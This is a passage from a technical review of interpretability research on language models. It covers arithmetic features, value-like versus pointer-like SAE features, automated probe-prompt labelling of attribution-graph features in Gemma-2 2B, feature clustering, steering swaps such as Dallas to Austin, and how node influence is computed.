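Feucht and colleagues identified the part of the residual stream that carries the result and copied it between prompts. When they copied it from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying from the months question into an addition problem tended to produce 14, or sometimes 114. Even when the model had answered a months question wrongly, such as twenty months after October, the copied result gave the correct sum in 63 per cent of interventions, so the model had often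 added correctly but failed to turn the sum into a month.

A set of 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP, about 0.2 per cent of that MLP, adds plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours. The neurons fall into groups that represent the sum with different periods, including 2, 5 and 10. A group with period 10 represents 5, 15 and 95 in the same way, so it carries the same information as features such as "sum = _5". Interventions could change either input separately before this MLP and could change the result after it.

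Shabalin and Piotrowski then looked for these neurons in three open transcoders. They found features that match the neurons in both encoder and decoder and have similar operand plots. Removing these features' contributions lowered the model's accuracy on addition from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent. Features that matched less closely wrote to the same part of the residual stream but had no strong effect, and Shabalin and Piotrowski consider them artefacts of transcoder training. At least some arithmetic features therefore correspond to actual parts of a model. The division into roles is less certain because CLT features may not be the simplest way to split up the computation, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge.

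The months questions also show why a list of promoted tokens can describe an operation poorly. The same result, 14, leads to "14" in one prompt and "February" in another, depending on how later layers use it.

### Value-like and pointer-like features

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues studied this kind of variation outside arithmetic in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. They borrowed two terms from programming, where a value is a piece of data and a pointer gives the location of one. A value-like feature represents fixed information, such as the fact that a city is in France. A pointer-like feature supports an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying the word that followed an earlier phrase.

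They used five tasks to find features of both kinds:

- **Literal Sequence Copying.** The prompt contains a string of random words and later repeats part of it. The model has to give the word that came next the first time.
- **Word Content.** Examples in the prompt link pairs of words to arbitrary labels, such as "produce" and "smell" to "find". The model has to spot a pair among other words and give its label.
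- **PrOntoQA.** The prompt states rules about invented categories, such as "Every storpist is a stopin", and the model has to complete one of them for a new name.
- **Token Translation.** After several examples of translation between two languages, the model has to translate another word.
- **RAVEL.** The model has to name the country of a city.

The first three depend on information in the prompt and supply pointer-like features, while RAVEL depends on knowledge from training and supplies value-like ones. Translation depends on both, because the prompt sets the task but the model has to know the words. Hoang and colleagues nevertheless include it with the pointer-like tasks in their main results.

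All the features come from SAEs of the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B. The researchers compared three types of SAE, each with about 65,000 features. A ReLU SAE keeps all positive activations, and a penalty during training keeps their number low. A TopK SAE keeps only a fixed number of the largest ones. A Matryoshka Batch TopK SAE applies such a limit across a batch of tokens and also trains smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one. The numbers of selected features were as follows:

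| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka Batch TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal Sequence Copying | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Word Content | 25 | 9 | 14 |
| PrOntoQA | 78 | 22 | 20 |
| Token Translation | 27 | 14 | 16 |
| RAVEL | 12,900 | 2,828 | 3,654 |

The large difference between RAVEL and the other tasks comes partly from how the researchers chose the features. For each of the first four tasks, they built 50,000 prompts from 1,000 templates or sets of examples, and used only prompts that the model answered correctly. A feature had to be active on the last token in at least 90 per cent of all prompts, and in at least 90 per cent of the prompts within 90 per cent of the sets. These thresholds exclude features that are active only for particular words.

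For RAVEL, an automatic search looked for features to transfer from a prompt about one city to a prompt about another. For example, transferring features from a Tokyo prompt to a Paris prompt had to make the model say that Paris is in Japan, without changing its answers about other attributes of Paris, such as its language or continent.

Some pointer-like features recur across tasks. In the TopK SAE, four of the five copying features are also among the nine Word Content features. None of the features from the first four tasks appear in the RAVEL set for the same SAE.

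### Measuring how a feature's effects vary

Hoang and colleagues call their method Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis. It removes the same feature in up to 64 contexts and compares the resulting changes in the model's logits. For each context, the model runs twice from the SAE's layer onwards. One run uses the SAE's full reconstruction of the residual stream, and the other uses the reconstruction without the feature. The effect in context c is

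Δ(c) = logits without the feature − logits with the feature

Using the reconstruction in both runs keeps the SAE's error out of the comparison. The immediate change to the residual stream is the feature's decoder vector multiplied by minus its activation, so it always has the same direction. Any difference in direction between the final effects must therefore arise in the later layers.

Each Δ is a list with one number per token in the vocabulary. The method scales every Δ to length 1, so that only its direction counts, and measures how similar the directions are. If v₁ to vₙ are the scaled effects in n contexts, their agreement is the average dot product over all pairs:

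C = (sum of vᵢ · vₖ over all pairs with i ≠ k) / (n(n − 1))

If C is 1, the feature changes the logits in the same direction every time. A feature is classified as a directed ray if C is at least 0.8. Steering usually relies on the assumption that a feature pushes the output in one direction, as a directed ray does.

If a feature isn't a ray, the method tests for other patterns in a fixed order. The effects may lie along one line but point in opposite directions, or form several tight groups. They may also lie in a space of only a few dimensions, either as they are or after subtracting their average. If the effects fit none of these patterns, the method checks weaker descriptions, such as "diffuse". Features that don't fit the weaker descriptions have an undefined geometry. Features with fewer than eight usable effects receive no label, which excludes 8,750 of the 19,382 RAVEL features.

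The table gives the share of the remaining features in each class. The pointer-like column combines the four tasks and three SAEs, and counts a feature once for each task that selected it.

| Pattern of effects | Pointer-like (239) | Value-like, ReLU (7,715) | Value-like, TopK (1,167) | Value-like, Matryoshka (1,750) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefined | 66.5% | 61.7% | 37.8% | 43.4% |
| Diffuse or high-dimensional | 31.0% | 24.1% | 23.7% | 25.8% |
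| Few dimensions | 1.3% | 14.0% | 36.3% | 30.3% |
| Opposite directions or several groups | 0% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Directed ray | 1.3% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.3% |

Value-like and pointer-like features differ most clearly in the row for few dimensions, and this holds within each type of SAE. In the TopK SAE, for example, 36.3 per cent of value-like features are in this class, but only one of the 50 pointer-like features is. Directed rays are rare in both groups, with 3 among the pointer-like features and 25 among more than 10,000 value-like ones, so even a feature for a fixed fact hardly ever pushes the output in one consistent direction. For example, removing a feature for France might make the names of other countries more likely in one sentence and affect words for languages in another.

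Two thirds of the pointer-like features have no defined pattern. Of the 80 that have one, 74 have diffuse effects. Hoang and colleagues conclude that pointer-like effects are overwhelmingly diffuse, but a safer conclusion is that the method seldom finds a simple pattern for these features.

### How a copying feature can matter without promoting a fixed word

Scattered effects could mean that these features do very little. To check this, Hoang and colleagues removed all the features selected for a task at once, using only prompts that the model had answered correctly. They also removed the same number of other features that were active about as often and as strongly, and compared the results.

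Removing the selected features lowered accuracy more than removing comparison features in all 12 combinations of task and SAE. In the TopK SAE, accuracy fell from 100 to 18.4 per cent without the nine Word Content features, but averaged 93.6 per cent without nine comparison features. For copying in the same SAE, accuracy fell to 65.1 per cent without five selected features, compared with 95.7 per cent without the comparison features. The effect was smallest for copying in the ReLU SAE, where accuracy was 95.7 per cent without the selected features and 98.3 per cent without the comparison features.

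A feature can have strong effects that share no common direction. To simplify, suppose a copying feature is active in ten prompts, each with a different correct answer, such as "apple" in the first and "car" in the second. Removing the feature lowers the logit of the correct answer by 2 in each prompt and changes nothing else. Any two of these effects involve different words, so their dot product is zero, and C is zero as well. Averaged over the ten prompts, the feature raises each word's logit by only 0.2, compared with 2 in the prompt where that word is correct.

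The feature's decoder vector can't contain all these words. It more likely signals later layers to retrieve a word from the prompt, and the prompt determines which one. The feature still has a direct logit effect, because any decoder vector has one, but the tokens it promotes most may have nothing to do with copying. An output score based on those tokens would probably be low. A researcher who relied on either measure could easily dismiss the feature as irrelevant to the output.

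The evidence for this account is indirect. The accuracy tests removed whole sets of features, but the geometric analysis removed one feature at a time. Some features in a set may contribute little, and their scattered effects could be mostly noise. A more direct test would be to check whether removing a single copying feature consistently lowers the logit of whichever word is correct.

Addition features would also make a useful test because their roles are already known. "add _9" should have scattered effects, since the answer depends on the other number. The effects of "sum = _95" should be much more consistent within addition problems. Hoang and colleagues didn't include arithmetic tasks.

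Their study covers one layer of one fairly small model, and it examines residual-stream SAEs rather than the transcoders used in most attribution graphs. The logits also combine the effects of everything after layer 12. A feature might have a simple and consistent effect on layer 13 that becomes scattered only in later layers. Repeating the analysis layer by layer could show where this happens.

The different selection methods are a more serious problem for comparing the two groups. The pointer-like features had to be active across prompts with many different answers, which favours features that aren't tied to any one answer. The value-like features had to change the answer from one country to another, which favours features with an organised effect on the output. Part of the difference between the groups may therefore come from how they were selected. Selecting both groups by the same rule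 would show how much of the difference remains.

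## Sorting features automatically with probe prompts

Software makes it easier to apply one rule to every feature. In *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Birardi (2025) runs a model on several short, purpose-written sentences called probe prompts. The software then sorts the features of an attribution graph by where in each sentence they are most active. Every label follows from thresholds that a user can inspect and change. In a 2026 revision, Birardi and Gonçalo Paulo examined how natural the resulting categories are and whether the labels help to steer the model. The experiments use Gemma-2 2B and a CLT with 2.5 million features.

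### From one prompt to a set of supernodes

The method starts from the attribution graph of a single prompt, such as "The capital of the state containing Wilmington is". It has six steps:

1. Rank the features by influence and keep the highest. The revised version keeps enough of them to hold 95 per cent of the total influence, usually between 200 and 700 features.
2. Have a language model list the concepts involved in the prompt and write a probe prompt for each. The probes for Wilmington include "A major city in Delaware, USA is Wilmington" and "The capital city of Delaware is Dover".
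3. Run the model on every probe and record the token on which each feature is most active, called its peak.
4. Summarise each feature's behaviour over all the probes, of which there are usually five.
5. Give the feature a role and a name by fixed rules.
6. Merge features that have the same role and name into a supernode.

The whole procedure takes 14 to 24 minutes per graph on one processor and typically produces 30 to 50 supernodes.

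When a feature peaks on a "functional" token such as "is", "the" or "of", the software looks for the nearest content word, such as "Delaware", within seven tokens. It searches forwards from "is" and "the", and backwards from "of". In the probe about Dover, a feature that peaks on "is" gets "Dover" as its target.

Two of the summary measures are

peak consistency = (probes in which the feature peaks on its most frequent peak token) / (all probes)

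sparsity = (highest activation − average activation) / (highest activation)

Suppose a feature has activations of 0, 0, 8 and 0 on a four-token probe. The average is 2, so the sparsity is 0.75. If the activations are 6, 7, 8 and 7, the average is 7 and the sparsity is 0.125. Low sparsity means that the feature is active on most of the probe's tokens.

### The four roles

Birardi set the thresholds by hand. The original hierarchy of rules is as follows:

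1. Semantic-Dictionary features detect one particular word. Their peak consistency is at least 0.80, and they peak on only one kind of token.
2. Semantic-Concept features respond to several content words with related meanings. They are in layers 0 to 3, or their peaks fall reliably on content words.
3. Relationship features are active across whole phrases that connect concepts. Their median sparsity is below 0.45.
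4. Say-X features promote a particular word. They peak on functional tokens in at least half of the probes, do so with a consistency of at least 0.90, and are in layer 7 or later.

When a feature qualifies for several roles, a weighted score determines which one it gets. Peak consistency makes up 40 per cent of the score, fit with the role 30 per cent, layer 20 per cent and sparsity 10 per cent. Features that meet the conditions on fewer than 60 per cent of the probes stay ungrouped.

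The revised version reserves Semantic-Concept for deeper layers. It also adds a fallback branch to Semantic-Dictionary for shallow-layer features that resemble word detectors but whose peak token varies.

The roles correspond roughly to input, abstract and output features:

| Role | Closest type | Example | Where the example is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic-Dictionary | Input | "iPhone", layer 0 | On "iPhone", and hardly at all on "Apple" |
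| Semantic-Concept | Input or abstract | "Hopper", layer 4 | On "Hopper", "painter" and "paintings" |
| Relationship | Abstract | "(capital) related", layer 7 | On nearly every word of a prompt about a state capital |
| Say-X | Output | "Say (founder)", layer 11 | On "by" and "is", usually just before a founder |

The categories correspond least closely to the usual ones for abstract features. Some Semantic-Concept features respond to such closely related tokens that they would usually count as input features. Relationship features are abstract only in the sense that no single token describes them. The rule measures how widely a feature is active but not what the active passages have in common, so a polysemantic feature could also satisfy it. The scheme has no category for function features such as "add 9" or for features that mainly suppress tokens.

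More importantly, Say-X differs from the usual idea of an output feature because its rule never measures a feature's effect on the output. It depends only on where the feature is active and which words are nearby. The rule assumes that a feature active just before "Austin" helps to produce "Austin". Similar reasoning led researchers to mislabel addition features in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The location of a peak can also mislead when the peak is weak. On the prompt "The company that makes Oracle Database was founded by", the "Say (founder)" feature has an activation of 22.4 on the last word. On the probes, its activation on "is" never exceeds 3.1, but the rules give these small peaks as much weight as large ones. The fallback branch labels a layer-3 feature "Island" because it responds to that word in "Rhode Island", with activations between 8.1 and 9.6, but its highest activation, 11.5, occurs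 on the word "is" in a probe that doesn't mention Rhode Island.

The method also depends on a list of functional words in the prompt's language. When Birardi applied the English version to a French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit", it produced no valid groups. Adding French functional words and excluding more uninformative tokens restored the grouping.

### A "say" feature that resembles a detector for "is"

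Feature 74108 in layer 20 shows why the method needs several prompts. It is most active on the final "is" in "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Someone who saw only this prompt might think the feature detects that word.

On the probes, the feature responds most strongly to "is" and "the". Its highest activation, 63.31, comes right before the word "capital". It fails the Semantic-Dictionary rule because it peaks on more than one kind of token. It meets the conditions for Say-X because its peaks fall consistently on functional tokens and it is in a late layer. The software therefore names it 'Say "capital"'.

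The role seems reasonable, but the name is less certain. On the probe "The capital city of Texas is Austin", the feature peaks on "is", where the next word is "Austin" rather than "capital". The peaks alone can't show whether it promotes the word "capital", the names of capitals or both, but its direct logit effect or a steering experiment could help to decide.

In the same graph, seven features in layer 0 also peak on "is". The software classes them as word detectors because it only allows Say-X features from layer 7 onward. This is probably correct for layer 0, but the result depends on the layer requirement as well as on how the features behave.

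### How natural the categories are

Fixed thresholds could divide a continuous range of features at arbitrary points. To check this, Birardi and Paulo examined about 8,000 features from graphs on four subjects. They moved each of the four main thresholds up and down by 10 per cent. This changed the role of only 0.05 to 1.5 per cent of features, so few features lie close to a boundary.

This stability comes partly from how coarse the measures are. With five probes, peak consistency can only be a multiple of 0.2, so lowering its threshold from 0.80 to 0.72 changes nothing.

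Clustering gives a less favourable result for the four roles. Birardi and Paulo described each feature by six summary measures and let three standard methods determine the number of groups:

- A method that looks for dense regions found 13 clusters, leaving out isolated features.
- Hierarchical clustering favoured eight.
- A statistical model that treats the data as a mixture of bell-shaped groups favoured ten.

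None of the methods gave four as the best number of clusters. Birardi and Paulo then compared the clusters with the roles using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for groupings that agree only by chance. With exactly four clusters, the index was about 0.51 over all the features and ranged from 0.24 to 0.60 within single subjects. It rose to about 0.62 with around ten clusters, the best number according to the mixture model. The Semantic-Dictionary features form two separate regions, probably because the fallback branch collects a different kind of feature.

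These results fit Birardi and Paulo's conclusion that the roles are a deliberately coarse version of a finer structure. But the clustering relies on the same kinds of measures as the rules, so it can show whether the thresholds follow gaps in those measures, but not whether the measures capture what the features do.

An earlier comparison has a similar weakness. In the graph for Michael Jordan's sport, Birardi compared the supernodes with groups formed from the cosine similarity of activation patterns. Features in the same supernode agreed more often on their peak token, with a score of 0.425 against 0.183 for the cosine-similarity groups. This is expected, because the method uses peak tokens to form and name supernodes.

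Features' names vary more between graphs than their roles do. Of 148 features shared by the Dallas and Oakland graphs, 119 belonged to the same supernode in both. Another 15 were called "Say (Austin)" in the Dallas graph and "Say (Sacramento)" in the Oakland graph, so they can't be specific to either city. They may promote capitals in general, or indicate that an answer is due. The software names them after a nearby word, so their names change with the probes even if their effects stay the same.

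Across all pairs of US states, 7.3 per cent of shared features received names that didn't correspond in this way. For graphs about books, the figure was 39.7 per cent, perhaps because the software handles literary names badly.

### What the roles can show about depth

Say-X features are mostly in late layers, but this isn't independent evidence that a feature's type depends on its layer, because the sorting itself uses layer. The Say-X rule excludes layers 0 to 6, the rules for semantic features treat shallow layers differently, and the score used to resolve overlaps includes layer. Even a random collection of features would show some relation between role and depth after this sorting. An independent test would assign roles without using layer and then check where each role occurs.

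Comparisons that don't use the roles avoid this problem. Birardi tested whether 39 features from the Dallas graph behaved the same way on the equivalent prompt about Oakland. The 25 that did had an average layer of 6.3, while the other 14 averaged 16.4. Dallas and Oakland turned out to be an unusually similar pair, but the later study found a similar trend. In all four subjects, the proportion of features shared between graphs for different entities was 1.4 to 3.0 times as high in early layers as in late ones. This suggests that late features are more specific to the entity. It doesn't show that they are output features, since a late feature could be specific to Dallas without promoting any particular word.

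### Swapping one answer for another

If the labels are accurate, they should help a researcher choose which features to change. Birardi and Paulo tested this by trying to replace the model's answer to one question with the answer to another. In one example, the prompt was about the capital of the state containing Colorado Springs. They multiplied the contributions of features for Colorado by −2 and added features from a graph about Detroit at 20 times their normal activation. "Lansing", the capital of Michigan, rose from 342nd to first in the model's ranking.

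The experiments cover all ordered pairs of 50 US states, 10 books, 12 products and 10 paintings. A swap counts as a hit if the new answer appears in the text the model generates. One word of the answer or a matching first token is enough, so the test is lenient, but it is the same for every set of features.

There were two kinds of control. The random control uses the same number of features in each layer, drawn from outside the named supernodes. The influence-matched control takes the most influential features of each graph until their total influence equals that of the labelled set. The table gives hit rates after a search for the best steering strength:

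| Subject | Labelled, best of seven combinations | Labelled, all concepts | Influence-matched | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 72.8% | 43.1% | 4.2% | 0.7% |
| Books | 77.8% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| Products | 41.7% | 25.8% | 1.1% | 7.6% |
| Paintings | 18.9% | 11.1% | 7.1% | 1.1% |

The best labelled sets clearly beat both controls, but they also had more chances to succeed. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of labelled concepts and kept the best result. The influence-matched control had one set of features per pair, and the random control had three.

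The column for all concepts is a fairer comparison with the influence-matched control, because both use a single set. The labelled features still lead by a wide margin for US states and products, by 11 percentage points for books, and by only 4 for paintings.

Some of the control figures should be read with caution. The influence-matched run covered only 56 of the 90 painting pairs and, judging by the published percentages, 90 of the 132 product pairs. On these smaller sets, the best labelled combinations reached 16.1 per cent for paintings and 50.0 per cent for products. For US states, the random control has a published hit rate of 4.6 per cent at the default strength, but only 0.7 per cent when the researchers kept the best of several attempts. The best of several attempts should do at least as well as the average one, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. Both are far below the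 rates for labelled features.

### Automatic labels and human labels

A published version of the Dallas graph contains 22 features that a person sorted into five supernodes. Birardi and Paulo used it to compare human labels with their automatic ones. They started from each of the other 49 states and tried to make the model answer "Austin". They succeeded for 40 states with the automatic labels and 38 with the human labels.

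A difference of two states is too small to favour either method, and the test covers only one target. However, the human labels required amplifying an average of only 4 features per attempt, compared with 97 for the automatic labels. The automatic method seems to find the relevant features along with many that add little.

When the researchers shuffled the labels among the 22 human-selected features, none of the 49 swaps succeeded. The same seven combinations were available with the shuffled labels, so extra attempts alone don't explain the success of the human labels.

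Influence-ranked sets of 10 to 200 features succeeded for only one to six states. In an earlier run, similar sets had reached success rates of 63 to 82 per cent because they had inherited the automatic labels, which let the software try different combinations of concepts. Birardi and Paulo discarded that run as unfair to their method, since the control was using their labels.

The earlier run still suggests that influence ranking can find suitable features, and that the labels help mainly by showing which of them to leave out. Some of the gain could come from having seven attempts instead of one. Testing seven unlabelled subsets of each ranked set would separate these explanations.

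### Which concepts carry the answer

Each prompt involves three concepts, which Birardi and Paulo call fields. For US states, the prompt names a city, the model has to identify the state, and the answer is the capital. The table gives the hit rates for swapping one or more fields at the default strength:

| Subject | Named in the prompt | Intermediate | Answer | Intermediate and answer | All three |
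|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | City: 8.3% | State: 24.1% | Capital: 19.8% | 43.6% | 31.5% |
| Books | Character: 8.9% | Book: 63.3% | Author: 10.0% | 66.7% | 5.6% |
| Products | Product: 0.8% | Company: 9.1% | Founder: 16.7% | 34.1% | 23.5% |
| Paintings | Painting: 3.3% | Painter: 1.1% | First name: 6.7% | 1.1% | 3.3% |

The intermediate concept is the most effective single field for US states and books, and the answer is the most effective for products and paintings. The published overall averages overstate the answer's hit rate, giving it as 24.7 per cent when the four figures in the table average 13.3 per cent.

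For three of the subjects, adding the concept named in the prompt makes the swap less successful. The effect is largest for books, where adding the character lowers the hit rate from 66.7 to 5.6 per cent. Choosing the right concepts can evidently matter more than changing as many relevant features as possible.

A field is a concept in the prompt, not a role, and the software assigns supernodes to fields by name. The city field can therefore include both features that detect "Dallas" and features that promote it, so the low figure for "city" doesn't show that input features are poor at steering. The experiment doesn't compare Semantic-Dictionary features with Say-X features, although the same data would allow it.

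Failed swaps show where the labels are imprecise. In a swap from Vermont to Kansas, the model named the Kansas city of Hutchinson instead of the capital, Topeka. The features labelled "Kansas" apparently represented the state's cities in general. In a swap from Windows to the headset maker Oculus, amplifying the company features produced "Rift", a product, instead of the founder's name.

Removing the original answer was much easier than installing a new one. At the default strength, labelled features removed it in 92.8 per cent of swaps between US states, and random features in 83.4 per cent. For the other three subjects, random features removed it more often than labelled ones. Losing the original answer is therefore weak evidence that a label is correct, and getting a specific new answer in its place is more convincing.

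### Grouping features by other evidence

The method in *ADAG* includes the effect on the output that probe prompting leaves out. To compare two units on a prompt, it calculates how similar the contributions they receive from the prompt tokens are (a) and how similar their contributions to the likely next tokens are (b). It then sets negative values to zero and takes the harmonic mean:

s = 2ab / (a + b)

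If a is 0.9 and b is 0.1, s is 0.18, while the ordinary average of a and b is 0.5. Two units that respond to the same token but push the output in opposite directions have a similarity of zero. The method averages s over many prompts, then uses a clustering algorithm to divide the units into groups.

On questions about state capitals, 0.0 per cent of pairs of neurons in the same group had opposite effects on every output, compared with 10.3 per cent under a standard clustering method. The test used MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but the grouping method would also work with transcoder features.

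The resulting groups often had the effects their labels suggested. On the Dallas question, switching off a group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off a group for the first token of a capital's name made the model answer "Texas".

*ADAG* found that the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers, so a deeper unit that peaks on "is" may be responding to something much earlier in the text. The method also doesn't determine how many types of unit there are, since a person chooses the number of groups, which was 64 for the capitals.

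Patel and colleagues give written feature descriptions to a language model instead of using thresholds or clustering algorithms. The model proposes supernodes for the 50 most influential features, assigns the remaining features to them, and then merges or removes unsuitable groups. The researchers instruct it not to merge a "say X" feature with a feature for X itself. Of the graphs for 100 questions about the capital of a state or country, 97 had a supernode for the intermediate place, such as Texas.

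To compare these supernodes with human ones, Patel and colleagues asked a language model to pick out which of ten feature descriptions belonged to a given supernode. It succeeded for 80.8 per cent of automatic supernodes and 66.6 per cent of human ones of similar size. This test favours the automatic method because that method groups features using the same kind of descriptions. When the model had to recognise activating texts instead, the scores were almost equal, at 81.7 and 81.8 per cent.

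High scores on such tests don't guarantee that the groups explain anything. Patel and colleagues ran their method on about 200 addition problems and got 1,885 supernodes. Only 12 had names that described an arithmetic mechanism, while 65 per cent just named tokens, such as particular digits. On a sample of these graphs, the language model still matched features to supernodes 87 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

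## How feature types are arranged along the paths from prompt to answer

The model's answer depends on how its features connect. Lindsey and colleagues report that in most prompts the paths start from input features, pass through more abstract ones and end at output features. Individual graphs follow this order only loosely. Some paths skip a stage, several paths usually lead to the same answer, and some connections make an answer less likely.

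### From words to letters to "DAG"

In the graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", each word whose initial is still missing has its own path. Input features on "Digital" activate features that promote the letter D. Ameisen and colleagues label these "say D_", where the underscore stands for another letter. Input features on "Analytics" activate "say _A". "Say D_" and "say _A" both contribute to "say DA_", which leads to "say DAG". "Group" has a similar path for the letter G.

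The three words come before the answer, so attention heads have to copy information from each word to the last position, where the letter features amplify it. Each group of features also has a direct edge to the logit for "dag". This edge passes through attention heads but no other features.

The paths from the words to their letters contain no abstract features. The abstract features in this graph act alongside those paths. Features for being inside an acronym, and for an N at the start of one, have positive edges to the logit. They help establish that the next token should continue an acronym, while the word features supply the letters. "National" has hardly any influence on the answer, since the N is already in the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly by changing which tokens attention heads attend to, which the graph doesn't explain.

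To test the graph, the researchers suppressed one group of features at a time by reversing the sign of its activations. Suppressing the features for a word weakened the features for its first letter. Suppressing either the "Digital" or the "Analytics" features weakened the "say DA_" features, as one would expect of features that combine two letters.

Suppressing "say _A" or "say DA_" at this strength had only a minor effect on the answer. The "say _A" supernode contains one feature, while "say D_" contains six, and "say _A" affects the logit mostly through "say DA_". Suppressing "say _A" five times as strongly did affect the answer. An intervention can therefore have a weak effect because the supernode is small, even when the step is important.

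### Two parallel paths to "basketball"

The 18-layer research model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", at a probability of 65 per cent. One path runs from "plays" and "sport" to "say a sport" features, which favour the right kind of answer by raising the logits of basketball, football and other sports. The other path runs from features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities to basketball features, which favour the correct sport by raising the logit of "basketball" and lowering that of "football".

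In a single chain, suppressing an early group of features should weaken every later group. Here, suppressing either the "sport" features or the "Michael Jordan" features strongly affected the answer but had much less effect on the other group, which supports the view that the paths run in parallel. Suppressing the basketball features in the middle of the second path also strongly affected the answer.

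An input feature can also act on the answer directly. The "Michael Jordan" features have direct edges to the "basketball" logit, as do features for the phrase "sport of". Attention heads carry information from the name to the last token in a form that raises the "basketball" logit without involving the basketball features.

The negative edges to "football" matter because probabilities depend on the differences between logits. Suppose a model has only two possible next words, "basketball" with a logit of 2 and "football" with a logit of 1. The probability of "basketball" is then about 73 per cent. Lowering the "football" logit to 0 increases it to about 88 per cent, and so does raising the "basketball" logit to 3. So the basketball features can make the right answer more likely by lowering the "football" logit as well as by raising the "basketball" logit.

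Lindsey and colleagues found the same two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and they say parallel paths were typical of the graphs they studied. Another example is addition, where the last digit and the size of the sum have separate paths.

### The unstated step between Dallas and Austin

The graph for "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" comes closest to the full order of input, abstract and output features. In simplified form it has these connections:

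- Features for "Dallas", with some help from features for "state", activate features for Texas.
- Features for "capital" activate "say a capital" features.
- The Texas and "say a capital" features both raise "Austin", partly through direct edges to the logit and partly by activating "say Austin" features.
- The "Dallas" features also have a direct edge to the "say Austin" features, which bypasses Texas.

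The Texas features represent a step that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The direct edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin" suggests that the model also uses a simpler association between the two cities. The direct and indirect routes form what biologists call a coherent feedforward loop, in which one element affects another both directly and through an intermediate, and both effects act in the same direction.

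Even here, the supernodes don't match the feature types exactly. Four features in the "capital" group respond most strongly to the exact word, while others respond to the idea of a capital in several languages. In the "say a capital" group, one feature promotes the capitals of US states. Another most strongly promotes tokens that seem unrelated to capitals, but it is often active just before the name of a country's capital. One of the "say Austin" features is active on text about landmarks in central Texas, but Lindsey and colleagues classify it by the token it promotes. For them, calling a feature an output feature is an overall judgement based on the tokens it promotes, the texts that activate it and its role in the graph.

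The researchers then suppressed each group by setting its features to −2 times their normal activation:

| Group suppressed | Model's completion |
|---|---|
| None | "Austin" at 98% |
| "state" | "Austin" at 91% |
| "Dallas" | "Albany" at 34%, "Sacramento" at 33% |
| Texas | Nothing above 11%, with "Austin" at 6% |
| "capital" | "Texas" at 66% |
| "say a capital" | "Texas" at 76%, with "Austin" at 1% |

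Most of these results fit the two paths. Without the "capital" features, the model still has information about Texas and outputs the state's name. It still outputs a capital without the "Dallas" features, but the wrong one. The answer hardly depends on the "state" features in the graph, presumably because "Dallas" is enough to identify Texas.

The results for "Dallas" and Texas are harder to reconcile. Suppressing the "Dallas" features also switches off the Texas features, so according to the simplified graph, suppressing either group should produce similar answers. But the model named other capitals with much confidence only when the "Dallas" features were suppressed. Either the simplified graph leaves out something important, or strong negative steering of the Texas features has side effects.

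Swapping in a different middle step gives more specific evidence. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features as before and added features from a prompt about a city elsewhere:

| City in the other prompt | Features added | Strength | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | 2× | "Sacramento" at 97% |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2× | "Atlanta" at 78% |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | "Victoria" at 92% |
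| Shanghai | China | 8× | "Beijing" at 66% |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | "Constantinople" at 93% |

The prompt still mentions Dallas, so these answers must come from the added features. The later part of the path evidently works for many places, not just Texas. The places that aren't US states needed four times the strength, perhaps because their features fit less naturally into a path that the word "state" helped to activate. These examples are selected successes, and in Birardi and Paulo's larger test on Gemma-2 2B, even the best combination of features failed in more than a quarter of swaps between states.

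### Adding up direct and indirect influence

In all three graphs, features affect the answer along several routes of different lengths. Node influence, the measure that Ameisen and colleagues use for pruning, combines these routes into one number. The calculation has four steps:

1. Replace every edge with its absolute value.
2. Divide the edges into each node by their sum, so that they add up to 1. The matrix A holds the results, with a row for each target and a column for each source.
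3. Define the strength of a path as the product of its edges, and add up the strengths of all paths between each pair of nodes.
4. Read off each node's total in the row for the logit. If the graph has several logits, take an average weighted by their probabilities.

The matrix A contains all paths of one edge, A² all paths of two edges, and so on. The totals in the third step are therefore

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

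where I is the identity matrix. The sum has a definite end because edges run only forwards through the model, so no path can go round in a circle.

Consider a toy graph with one input feature, one abstract feature, one output feature and one logit. The normalised edges are as follows:

| Target | From the input feature | From the abstract feature | From the output feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract feature | 1.0 | – | – |
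| Output feature | 0.2 | 0.8 | – |
| Logit | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The output feature has only its direct edge to the logit, so its influence is 0.70. The abstract feature has a direct edge and a path through the output feature:

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.76

The input feature has four paths. It reaches the logit directly, through the output feature, through the abstract feature, and through both in turn:

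0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 + 1.0 × 0.2 + 1.0 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 1.00

The output feature ranks first by direct effect and the input feature last, but ranking by total influence reverses the order. Only a tenth of the input feature's influence comes through its direct edge, so someone who looked only at the edges into the logit could easily dismiss it. Its total influence is exactly 1 because every path in the toy graph begins at that feature. In a real graph, paths begin at many token embeddings and error nodes, so a single input feature seldom has nearly as much influence.

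Influence does not show whether a feature raises or lowers the answer's logit, because the first step in calculating it removes the signs of the edges. Suppose the original edges in the toy graph have the same sizes as the normalised ones, and each feature is active whenever its input is positive. If all edges are positive, removing the abstract feature lowers the logit by 0.76. If the output feature instead lowers the logit by 0.7, removing the abstract feature raises the logit by 0.36. The logit loses the abstract feature's direct contribution of 0.2 but gains 0.56 because the output feature is 80 per cent weaker. The abstract feature's influence is 0.76 in both cases.

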